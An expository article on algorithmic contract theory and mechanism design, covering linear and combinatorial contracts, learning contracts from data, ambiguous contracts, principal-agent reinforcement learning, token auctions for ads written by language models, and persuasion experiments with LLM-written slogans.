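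The example depends on enormous differences between actions. If the highest expected reward is $H$ times the lowest, the best linear contract falls short by a factor of at most order $\log H$, however many actions there are. The same holds for the spread in costs. Dütting and colleagues regard these guarantees as surprisingly positive, but they are a weak reason to use commissions. With ten actions, the guarantee based on the number of actions is only a tenth of what the best contract earns. Most of the loss isn't due to linearity, since any contract that never pays less for a better result can fall short by a factor of $n-1$.

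The better argument for commissions is that principals rarely know the exact probabilities. Suppose the principal knows each action's cost and expected reward, but not how the reward varies around its average. A linear contract still pays $\alpha R_i$ on average, so she can predict what the agent will do and what she will earn. The same paper proves that no other contract has a better worst case. To see why, suppose the worst result is worth nothing and every action leads either to that result or to the best one. With only two results, any contract amounts to a fixed payment plus a share of the reward, and the principal does at least as well without the fixed payment.

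Gabriel Carroll had proved in 2015 that linear contracts give the best worst-case guarantee to a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Both results assume a very cautious principal. Dütting, Tal Alon, Yingkai Li and Talgam-Cohen dropped this assumption in *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) and showed that a linear contract is close to optimal on average if the principal is uncertain enough about what kind of agent she faces.

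### Many actions and many agents

A web designer can test a site on phones, compress the images, rewrite the text, or do any combination of these. Thirty such actions allow more than a billion combinations, too many to solve a linear program for each. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Contracts*, studied this problem for projects that either succeed, with a reward of 1, or fail. Let $f(S)$ be the probability of success if the agent takes the set of actions $S$, and $c(S)$ the total cost. With share $\alpha$, he chooses the set with the highest value of

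$$f(S) - \frac{c(S)}{\alpha}.$$

The agent makes the same choice as a shopper who values bundles at $f$ and faces a price for each action equal to its cost divided by $\alpha$. Raising the agent's share is like cutting every price by the same percentage.

Suppose success brings a reward of 1, and an agent can take two simple actions that cost him 0.1 each. Either one gives a 30% chance of success, and together they give 50%. A harder action costs 0.3 and gives 60%, and adding the simple ones doesn't raise that chance. As his share of the reward rises, the agent takes one simple action at 1/3, both at 1/2, and the harder one instead at 1. The principal earns 0.2, 0.25 and 0 at these critical shares, so she offers him half. Any share in between would cost her more than the critical share below it without changing what he does.

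This method is fast if there are few critical shares. Dütting and colleagues proved that there are few when $f$ satisfies *gross substitutes*, which means that raising the price of some actions never makes the shopper drop another action whose price is unchanged. In that case, each time the agent changes his set of actions as his share rises, he either adds one action or swaps one for a more costly one. If the actions are ranked by cost, each change raises the sum of the ranks in his set. That sum can't exceed $n(n+1)/2$, so the number of critical shares grows at most like $n^2$. The example above violates gross substitutes because the harder action replaces two others at once.

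If rewards have only diminishing returns, known as *submodularity*, the number of critical shares can grow exponentially, and finding the best contract is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The principal can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum if she can work out the agent's response to any given share. But if she can only look up success probabilities, no efficient algorithm guarantees a constant fraction of the optimum unless P = NP, as Ezra, Feldman and Maya Schlesinger showed in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023). These results assume that the costs of actions add up. In *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026), Dütting, Feldman, Yoav Gal-Tzur and Aviad Rubinstein study how much information an algorithm needs when both rewards and costs may depend on the combination of actions.

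The number of possible results can also grow exponentially. In *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020), by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, a result is any subset of $m$ items, so there are $2^m$ possible results. An efficient algorithm still finds the best linear contract.

Teams have the further problem of free riding. In an example from Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, effort costs each of two agents 0.25. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one of them works and 0.75 if both do. The principal can hire one agent for half the reward and keep 0.25. If she wants both to work, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so each would demand the entire reward to cover his cost. She would have to pay out twice what she receives. In general, if she wants the agents in $S$ to work, she earns

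$$g(S) = \Big(1 - \sum_{i\in S} \frac{c_i}{f(S) - f(S\setminus\{i\})}\Big) f(S).$$

Finding the best team is NP-hard even if the agents' contributions add up. For submodular and XOS success probabilities, Dütting and colleagues found efficient algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. Agents who contribute little are a problem because they need large shares of the reward. The algorithm therefore gives each agent an artificial price proportional to the square root of his cost and finds the team with the highest success probability net of these prices. Each member adds at least his price to the team's success probability, which is at least half that of the best team. The team may still be too expensive, so the algorithm removes members until the rest will work for at most half the reward in total. A lemma ensures that the remaining members keep at least half of their original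 contributions. In a simplified version of the proof, the guarantee is only 1/128 of the optimum, so the result shows what efficient algorithms can do in principle.

The table shows how close efficient algorithms can get if they can look up success probabilities and solve the shopper's problem at any prices.

| Success probability | One agent, many actions | Team whose members each work or don't |
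|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact optimum | Arbitrarily close |
| Gross substitutes | Exact optimum | Constant fraction |
| Submodular or XOS | Arbitrarily close | Constant fraction, but not arbitrarily close |
| Subadditive | Arbitrarily close | With $n$ agents, at best a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

The drop in the last row is abrupt, and it occurs even for subadditive functions that are within a constant factor of a submodular one. Guarantees for auctions usually weaken more gradually. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024), by the same four co-authors, extended the constant-fraction guarantee for submodular rewards to teams whose members can each combine several actions.

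### Learning a contract from data

All these algorithms take the agent's costs and success probabilities as input. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) considered a principal who instead has complete profiles of a random sample of agents from a population whose costs and abilities vary. She wants one contract that does well on average across the population.

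The number of profiles she needs depends on how flexible the contracts are, which is measured by their *pseudo-dimension*. This is the largest $d$ for which some $d$ profiles can be given target payoffs so that, for every subset of them, some contract meets the targets on exactly that subset. For linear contracts, it grows only like $\log n$. Each agent changes action at most $n-1$ times as his share rises, so the payoffs from $d$ profiles cross their targets at most about $2dn$ times. The subset of profiles that meet their targets changes only at these crossings, so all $2^d$ subsets can occur only if $d$ is at most roughly $\log n$.

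With rewards scaled to at most 1, suppose the principal wants to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best linear contract with probability $1-\delta$. According to the 2025 paper, a number of profiles of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, removed the term $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which brings the number down to the lower limit that Dütting and colleagues had proved. The principal simply picks the share that would have earned the most on the sample. The sharper proof uses the fact that a higher share never lowers the expected reward. This settles how the number grows, but not how large it is. With the constants in the theorem, which Høgsgaard didn't try to optimise, coming within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about three million profiles.

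If payments can differ for each of $m$ results but have an upper limit, the number of profiles needed grows roughly in proportion to $m$. Without that limit, no finite sample is enough. The pseudo-dimension is about the same in both cases, but unlimited payments make the principal's possible losses unbounded, so the usual statistical guarantees fail.

A principal who can't observe effort will rarely know what it costs, so she will rarely have complete profiles. In their introduction, Dütting and colleagues summarise work by Banghua Zhu and co-authors (2023) on a principal who tries out contracts and sees only the results. After $T$ rounds with general contracts, her average loss per round may still be of order $T^{-1/(m+2)}$, even if she always faces the same agent. With ten possible results ($m = 10$), and ignoring constants, reducing the loss to 0.1 would take $10^{12}$ rounds. With linear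 contracts it would take about 1,000, because offering slightly too large a share costs her only slightly more.

Offering slightly too little is more dangerous, because the agent may switch to a different action, causing a sudden drop in the principal's payoff. Ordinary neural networks smooth over such jumps, so *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023), by Tonghan Wang, Dütting, Dima Ivanov, Talgam-Cohen and Parkes, introduces networks that can represent them. The method is a counterpart to deep learning for auctions and suits problems with so many actions and results that linear programming becomes slow.

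### Contracts that are vague on purpose

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a principal can gain from being vague in a contract. Many contracts ask for "due diligence" or "superior materials" without defining them, which economists usually explain by the difficulty of writing everything down. In the paper's model, the principal announces several payment rules, and the agent doesn't know which will apply. He judges each action by the rule that pays him least for it. Every rule must cost the principal the same for the action he chooses, since otherwise he would expect her to use the cheapest.

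Suppose results A and B are each worth 2 to the principal. The agent can spend 0.25 to prepare for A alone or B alone, and he then gets that result half the time. Or he can spend 0.75 to prepare for both, and he then always gets one of the two, with equal probability. The best ordinary contract pays 1 for either result, so he prepares for both and the principal keeps 1. Suppose she instead promises 1.5 for one of the two results without saying which. If he prepares only for A, he may get no pay because she may have chosen B. If he prepares for both, he earns 0.75 on average whichever result she chose, which exactly covers his cost, and she keeps 1.25 on average.

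With $n$ actions and positive rewards, the best ambiguous contract can earn the principal up to $n-1$ times as much as the best ordinary one. It needs at most $n-1$ rules, each of which pays for a single result. The agent can gain too if the contract leads him to a more productive action, but the principal can also use ambiguity to take money the agent would otherwise have kept. Linear contracts protect the agent from this because the smaller of two possible shares is worse for him whichever action he takes, so the principal gains nothing by including the larger one.

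The agent can also protect himself by flipping a coin to decide whether to prepare for A or for B. He then gets each result a quarter of the time and earns 0.375 under either rule, at a cost of 0.25. His net gain is 0.125, whereas preparing for both gains him nothing. Dütting and colleagues proved that ambiguity never benefits the principal if the agent can randomise. Their results therefore apply only to agents who expect the worst and don't randomise.

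A contract with dozens of rules would be impractical. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) limits the number of rules to $k$ and shows that the principal can still earn at least $1/(n-k)$ of what she could earn without the limit. Having one rule too few can halve her earnings. To find the best $k$ rules, she has to divide the agent's alternatives into $k$ groups and design one rule to deter each group. This is easy when $k$ is 1 or close to $n$, but NP-hard for many values in between.

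### AI agents and payments

In their survey *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen expect contract tools to play a crucial role as people delegate more complex tasks to AI agents. Contract theory assumes that the agent always finds its best response, and they suggest that programmed agents may come closer to such "hyper-rationality" than people do. They add that these settings may involve difficulties that classic theory doesn't address, namely huge numbers of actions and results, a large pool of agents to choose from, and machine learning on all sides.

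In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes marketing campaigns. Providers usually charge by the token or by subscription, but a contract could tie payment to profit or audience engagement. They argue that this would align incentives and improve performance, but they test neither claim. They also describe assumptions about rationality and commitment as shifting, a challenge they leave for future work.

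In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with software agents trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to teach a program to collect as much reward as possible. In their model, a task has many steps. At each step the principal offers payments, the agent acts, and the result determines what happens next. Their algorithm finds the agent's best response to the current contracts, then the principal's best contracts for that agent, and repeats. It gets the last step right first, then the last two, and so on, so a task with $T$ steps takes at most $T+1$ rounds. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning each side does its best from every point in the task onwards, so the principal can't rely on threats she wouldn't want to carry out.

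For larger tasks, neural networks estimate the long-term value of each action. The principal's network recommends an action, and a linear program finds the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it. Training requires access to the agent's value estimates. One experiment used randomly generated projects with 1,023 possible situations, in which high effort led to the good result 90% of the time and low effort 10%. With an agent that responded perfectly, the learned contracts earned the principal about 2% less than the optimum. The recommended action was right in only about 90% of situations, so most mistakes probably had little effect on the principal's earnings.

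A harder test was the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. Each player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do best overall if they leave each other's coins alone, but selfish players fail to do this. Ivanov and colleagues trained a principal to maximise the players' total reward with small payments, then trained new players from scratch under its contracts. The new players followed 80–90% of its recommendations and came close to the best possible total, with payments of just over 30% of that total. Spending the same amount on a fixed percentage bonus worked much less well.

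With the initial contracts on a smaller 3 × 3 grid, players could gain 5–10% by ignoring the recommendations, and the total fell short of the optimum. The likely cause was a training shortcut that assumed a player either always follows or always ignores the recommendations. Extra payments worth 10% of the total reward fixed the problem.

The principal in the Coin Game sees every move, so the game leaves out the problem of unobserved effort that contracts are meant to solve. The players also respond to payments because training adds them to the reward the players learn to maximise. A language model that has finished training has no such built-in response to payments. In the marketing example, the provider would receive the payment, and a contract would work only if it led the provider to improve the model or use more computing power on the task.

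## Auctions and persuasion with language models, from 2023

Dütting's work on language models grew out of advertising. In *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2022), he, Dirk Bergemann, Renato Paes Leme and Song Zuo studied an auctioneer who knows more than the bidders about how likely users are to click, and who reveals only as much of this information as maximises revenue. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, including Dütting, summarise it this way in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024). The auction in the 2022 paper chooses among existing advertisements. Dütting, Paes Leme and Zuo then worked with Vahab Mirrokni and Haifeng Xu on advertisements that language models write during the auction.

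### Bidding on the next word

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a computer draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) considered several advertisers who share one advertising space. An airline and a hotel in Hawaii, for example, might both gain from a joint advertisement, although the space could also go to the highest bidder alone. In their token auction, each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid. At each step, the auction merges the models' probabilities according to the bids, draws a token and charges the advertisers.

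An advertiser can hardly put a value on every possible set of probabilities, so Dütting and colleagues assume only that some comparisons are clear. Suppose her model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She prefers a merged result of 0.7 and 0.3 to one of 0.8 and 0.2, because both give the first token too much probability, but 0.7 is closer to 0.6. She may or may not prefer 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, because the second result is further from her model but favours the token she likes best. In general, one result is better for her than another if, for every token, its probability is at least as close to her model's and isn't on the opposite side of it from the other result's.

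They then impose two conditions. An advertiser must pay more for one bid than for another exactly when it gets her a better result. And if one bid gets her a better result than another against some rival bids, it must never get her a worse one against different rival bids. Any two payments can be compared, so the first condition means that the results she can reach by changing her bid can be ranked. The second condition prevents rival bids from reversing this ranking. Dütting and colleagues proved that the bids in any auction meeting both conditions can therefore be relabelled so that a higher bid never gets a worse result, which makes the auction equivalent to one with a monotone merging rule.

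Under a monotone rule, a higher bid can only move each token's probability towards the advertiser's own, and never past it. The simplest such rule is linear merging, which takes the average of the probabilities weighted by the bids. In a blog post, also called *Mechanism design for large language models*, Duetting and Zuo (2025) give the example of the unfinished phrase "Mechanism Design for". Three models give the next token "Large" probabilities of 0.8, 1 and 0, and give the rest to "Generative". With bids of 1, 2 and 2, the merged probability of "Large" is

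$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{5} = 0.56.$$

### What a bidder pays for a token

One option, described in the blog post, is for bidders to pay their bids, for a total of 5. The paper has a second-price rule, which relies on *stable sampling*. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "Generative" if the number is below that token's probability. This probability is 0.5 if bidder 1 bids nothing, and her bid of 1 lowers it to 0.44. Her bid therefore changes the token only if the number falls between 0.44 and 0.5. In those 6% of cases, she pays her critical bid, the lowest that would have produced "Large", and otherwise she pays nothing.

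With more than two tokens, Dütting and colleagues proved that any monotone rule still allows such a procedure for each bidder. Each random draw leaves only two candidates, one for bids below a critical level and one for bids above it. A single procedure that is stable for all bidders at once doesn't always exist. However, a bidder's expected payment is the same under every stable procedure, so the auctioneer can calculate it directly:

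$$z_i(b_i) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{b_i} \Big( \|q(b') - p_i\|_1 - \|q(b_i) - p_i\|_1 \Big)\, db'.$$

Here $p_i$ is the bidder's own distribution, $q(b)$ is the merged one if she bids $b$, and the double bars add up the differences over all tokens. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would make payments negative. The order here follows from an earlier step in its proof.) For bidder 1, the formula becomes

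$$0.56 - \int_0^1 \frac{0.8b + 2}{b + 4}\, db \approx 0.028.$$

The other two pay about 0.24 and 0.31, so the auction raises 0.58 instead of 5 if the bids stay the same.

This is Myerson's formula with closeness to the bidder's distribution in place of the amount won. If a bidder values closeness, measured this way, at a fixed rate, her best bid is that rate. For other preferences the guarantee is weaker, because it isn't clear what a truthful bid would be, but she still pays more only for a better result.

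Dütting and colleagues also considered log-linear merging, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Both rules can be justified by how developers train language models. The linear rule gives the model that would result from training on all the advertisers' data, weighted by their bids. The log-linear rule gives the model that would result from later training with human feedback, using the advertisers' reward functions weighted by their bids.

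Log-linear merging isn't monotone. Suppose bidder 1's model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, her rival's model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the rival bids 1. If bidder 1 bids nothing, the merged distribution is the rival's. If she also bids 1, it is 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. Her bid moves the second and third probabilities towards hers, but it moves the first away from the 0.5 that both bidders wanted. Neither result is clearly better for her, so the second-price construction doesn't apply.

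### A demonstration with fictitious brands

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a custom version of Google's Bard that let them read the token probabilities. They made each advertiser's model by prompting Bard to write a one-sentence advertisement for that advertiser's brand. Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort could share an advertisement, while Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort were rivals. The table shows which brand names appeared as the first brand's share of the total bids fell.

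| First brand's share of bids | Alpha and Beta, linear | Alpha and Beta, log-linear | Gamma and Beta, linear | Gamma and Beta, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.75 | Both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.6 and 0.55 | Both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.5 | Both | Both | "Gamma Resort" | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.45 | Both | Both | "Beta Hotel" | Beta Resort |
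| 0.4 | Both | Beta | Gamma Hotel | Beta Resort |
| 0.25 and 0 | Beta | Beta | Beta Resort | Beta Resort |

The linear rule produced joint advertisements over a wide range of bids, but when the advertisers were rivals, it advertised two hotels that don't exist. It also named "Beta Hotel" at a share of 0.45, then returned to Gamma Hotel at 0.4. Some of this is chance, since the paper gives only one text for each setting. The mixed-up names probably come from the method, because one advertiser's model can supply the first half of a name and the other's model can supply the second. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix this.

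Several texts also contain offers that were not in the prompts, such as a week at the resort for $1,000 or 20% off all flights. A real advertiser would have to honour such offers or withdraw them. The demonstration shows that bids can steer the text, but it did not measure how users responded or what the advertisements were worth to advertisers.

### Can bidders misreport their models?

The token auction assumes that advertisers may bid strategically but supply their true models. Duetting and Zuo call this realistic because language models encode preferences in a "succinct and non-obvious way". An advertiser would find it hard to work out which false probabilities lead to a better text.

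For a single token, however, a bidder can easily gain by misreporting her probabilities. Suppose bidder 1 in the blog's example claims a probability of 1 for "Large" instead of 0.8. The merged probability rises from 0.56 to 0.6, which is closer to what she wants, and she pays about 0.046. To reach 0.6 while still reporting 0.8, she would have to bid 2 and pay about 0.087. The effect on a whole text is harder to predict, but in the demonstration an advertiser's model was only a prompt, which anyone can rewrite to push a brand harder.

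Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) raise this objection in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. They also object that an advertiser pays for tokens before knowing how the sentence ends. She might pay for "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the next token, the brand name, to a rival. Their third objection is that her spending grows with the length of the text. Dütting and colleagues had defended the token-by-token approach partly by arguing that language models don't plan ahead. That argument is weaker now that many models reason at length before they answer.

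Soumalias and colleagues propose an alternative, MOSAIC, which works with complete replies. A language model generates several candidates, and each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to her. The mechanism then picks one at random, favouring replies that the advertisers value and to which the platform's own model assigns high probability. As the number of candidates grows, the choice approaches the best possible balance between advertiser value and probability under the platform's model. Even with few candidates, the payments make truthful reporting optimal on average for each advertiser, whatever the others report. An advertiser can still pay more than a particular reply is worth to her, though in the experiments advertisers gained on average.

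Unlike MOSAIC, the auction in *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls individual tokens, and truthful reporting is still optimal at every step. Before each token, an advertiser reports how much she would value the rest of the text after each possible next token. The mechanism draws the token from a mixture of the advertisers' models. It then raises the weight of advertisers whose models made that token likely, and the final weights determine who gets the advertisement. In practice, advertisers couldn't calculate the values they are asked to report, so the platform estimates them with a trained model. Liu and colleagues tested the auction only in simulations, using advertiser values predicted by a model.

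Both alternatives also protect the user by penalising text that strays from what the platform's own model would write. The token auction has no such penalty because it is meant for space already set aside for advertising. Soumalias and colleagues nevertheless credit it with introducing the field. In a 2025 summary of their paper, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues list other work that followed, including auctions for places in a generated summary and for advertisements blended into answers to questions.

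### Paying for information

Advertisers may know things that would improve the text, such as what their customers want. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and colleagues assume that advertisers can misreport both this information and their preferences. In their main example, there are two advertisers and the mechanism chooses a single number, which could represent how adventurous a recommended holiday should be. Each advertiser wants the number to match the user's taste plus a bias of her own, and her loss is the square of the difference. The efficient choice is the best estimate of the user's taste plus the average bias.

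An advertiser who wants a higher number can report a larger bias or claim that her data show a taste for adventure. Separate payment formulas can give her an incentive to report her bias or her data truthfully, but Bergemann and colleagues proved that no payment based only on the advertisers' reports can do both.

They solve this by setting the payments after the user has responded. The platform uses clicks, follow-up questions or time spent reading to make its own estimate of what the user wanted. Each advertiser's payment then includes the other advertisers' gains, calculated from this estimate. Together with her own gain, this gives her a stake in everyone's total gain, so she wants the mechanism to have accurate information. In the example, if the biases differ by 2 and her data move the estimate of the user's taste by 3, she pays 1 for her bias on average and receives 9 for her data.

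Truthful reporting is optimal here only if the other participants also report truthfully, which is a weaker guarantee than in a second-price auction. The guarantee holds exactly if the platform learns the user's taste, or if its estimate is right on average and gains are proportional to the quantity it estimates. Otherwise the guarantee holds approximately, and the approximation gets closer as the data improve.

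The same approach shows when paying per click works. Suppose one advertiser values a click at 10 francs and gets clicks from 1% of users, while another values it at 7 and gets clicks from 5%. The second should win, since showing her advertisement is worth 0.35 francs, compared with 0.10 for the first. But if the winner pays the other's value per click, the first advertiser can claim that everyone will click, win, and pay only 7 francs for each of her rare clicks. This problem disappears if all advertisers have the same click rate. Otherwise, the platform needs an estimate of the loser's click rate, which it can't get from this auction because it never showed the loser's advertisement.

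For language models, Bergemann and colleagues add a charge for pulling the text away from what the platform's own model would produce. This removes the need to assume truthful reports, but the mechanism still requires knowing the general form of each advertiser's preferences. The paper has no experiments, so it remains unclear whether clicks and reading time provide enough information about what users want.

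### Press reports and Google's products

The trade press took the token auction as a preview of Google's plans. In the Search Engine Land article *Google's token auction*, the founder of a marketing agency predicts that advertisers will bid to shape what an AI system tells its users. The article also describes an experiment with Gemma 7B and two advertisers, one formal and one casual, that does not appear in the paper. Duetting and Zuo state in their blog post that its examples are hypothetical, and they announce no change to Google Ads. They also suggest a use outside advertising, in which models representing a company's stakeholders write a joint report.

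By May 2025, Google was showing advertisements in its AI-generated search results. According to Search Engine Land, these were labelled, clickable and visually distinct from the answer, which made them closer to the ranked slots of Dütting's early work than to a token auction. Three of his co-authors, Mirrokni, Paes Leme and Zuo, have also returned to slots in a paper on position auctions in AI-generated content, written with others but without Dütting. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) cites that paper.

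### Framing and signalling

A company can also influence customers by choosing what to tell them. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) distinguish between signals and framings. A *signal*, such as a discount that a shop offers only on certain products, depends on the facts. Customers who know the shop's policy can draw conclusions from the discount. A *framing*, such as a slogan for a whole product line, is the same whatever the facts are. It shapes what customers believe before they see any signal, and they need not form those beliefs rationally.

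A small change in framing can have a large effect. In a standard example, a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always recommends conviction if the defendant is guilty, and does so half the time if the defendant is innocent. (The paper accidentally swaps the two cases.) If the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 33%, a recommendation to convict raises it to 49.6%, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's wording raises the initial probability to exactly one third, the recommendation raises it to 50%, and the judge convicts about two thirds of defendants.

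Such jumps make it hard to find the best framing for a fixed set of signals. The framing produces one initial belief that the receiver combines with every signal, and a belief that makes one signal persuasive may make another unpersuasive. Dütting and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by linking it to the known hard problem of choosing a leader's strategy against followers of several types. The belief corresponds to the leader's strategy and each signal to a type of follower. The problem stays hard even if the sender can produce any belief and knows exactly which words produce it.

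Choosing framing and signals together is easier. For any given belief, linear programming finds the best signals, and small changes in belief no longer cause jumps. If the judge starts with a 33% belief in guilt, the prosecutor can recommend conviction for slightly fewer than half of the innocent defendants, and the judge convicts 66% of all defendants. Raising the belief to one third increases the conviction rate by less than one percentage point.

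Dütting and colleagues' algorithm finds a good combination by trying every belief whose probabilities are multiples of a suitable fraction and solving a linear program for each. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The result is not strictly comparable with the one for framing alone, because the algorithm allows recommendations that the receiver would do slightly better to ignore. It remains open whether the exact joint problem is also hard.

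The paper's Harvard co-authors ran the experiments, in which a fictional outdoor brand, Himalaya, wants to attract style-conscious customers. Its products are either chic or functional, and either durable or not. The slogan and product description are the framing, and the signals are an advertisement with a discount, an advertisement without a discount, or no advertisement. One language model writes a framing, another estimates what customers would believe after reading it, and a third scores its accuracy between 0 and 1. A linear program then calculates the brand's gain with the best signals. The first model receives the gain multiplied by the accuracy score, with explanations, and tries again. Because the two are multiplied, a misleading slogan can still score higher than an accurate one if it is persuasive enough.

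To check the estimates, the researchers used the real slogan and product description of the clothing company Patagonia. They asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 ten times each for the probabilities that a style-conscious customer would assign to the four product types. For every pair of types, they also asked 55 people recruited online which one such a customer would think more likely, and converted the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude's differed more but ranked the four types in the same order. The brand's calculated gain was similar with all three sets of estimates.

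Both models then improved on Patagonia's text for this audience. Claude made bolder changes and reached a higher score than GPT-5.2. The authors caution that Patagonia probably wrote its text for different customers. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.2 estimated the beliefs behind all the scores, and the comparison with people covered only the original text. Errors in those estimates may therefore account for part of the new slogans' higher scores.
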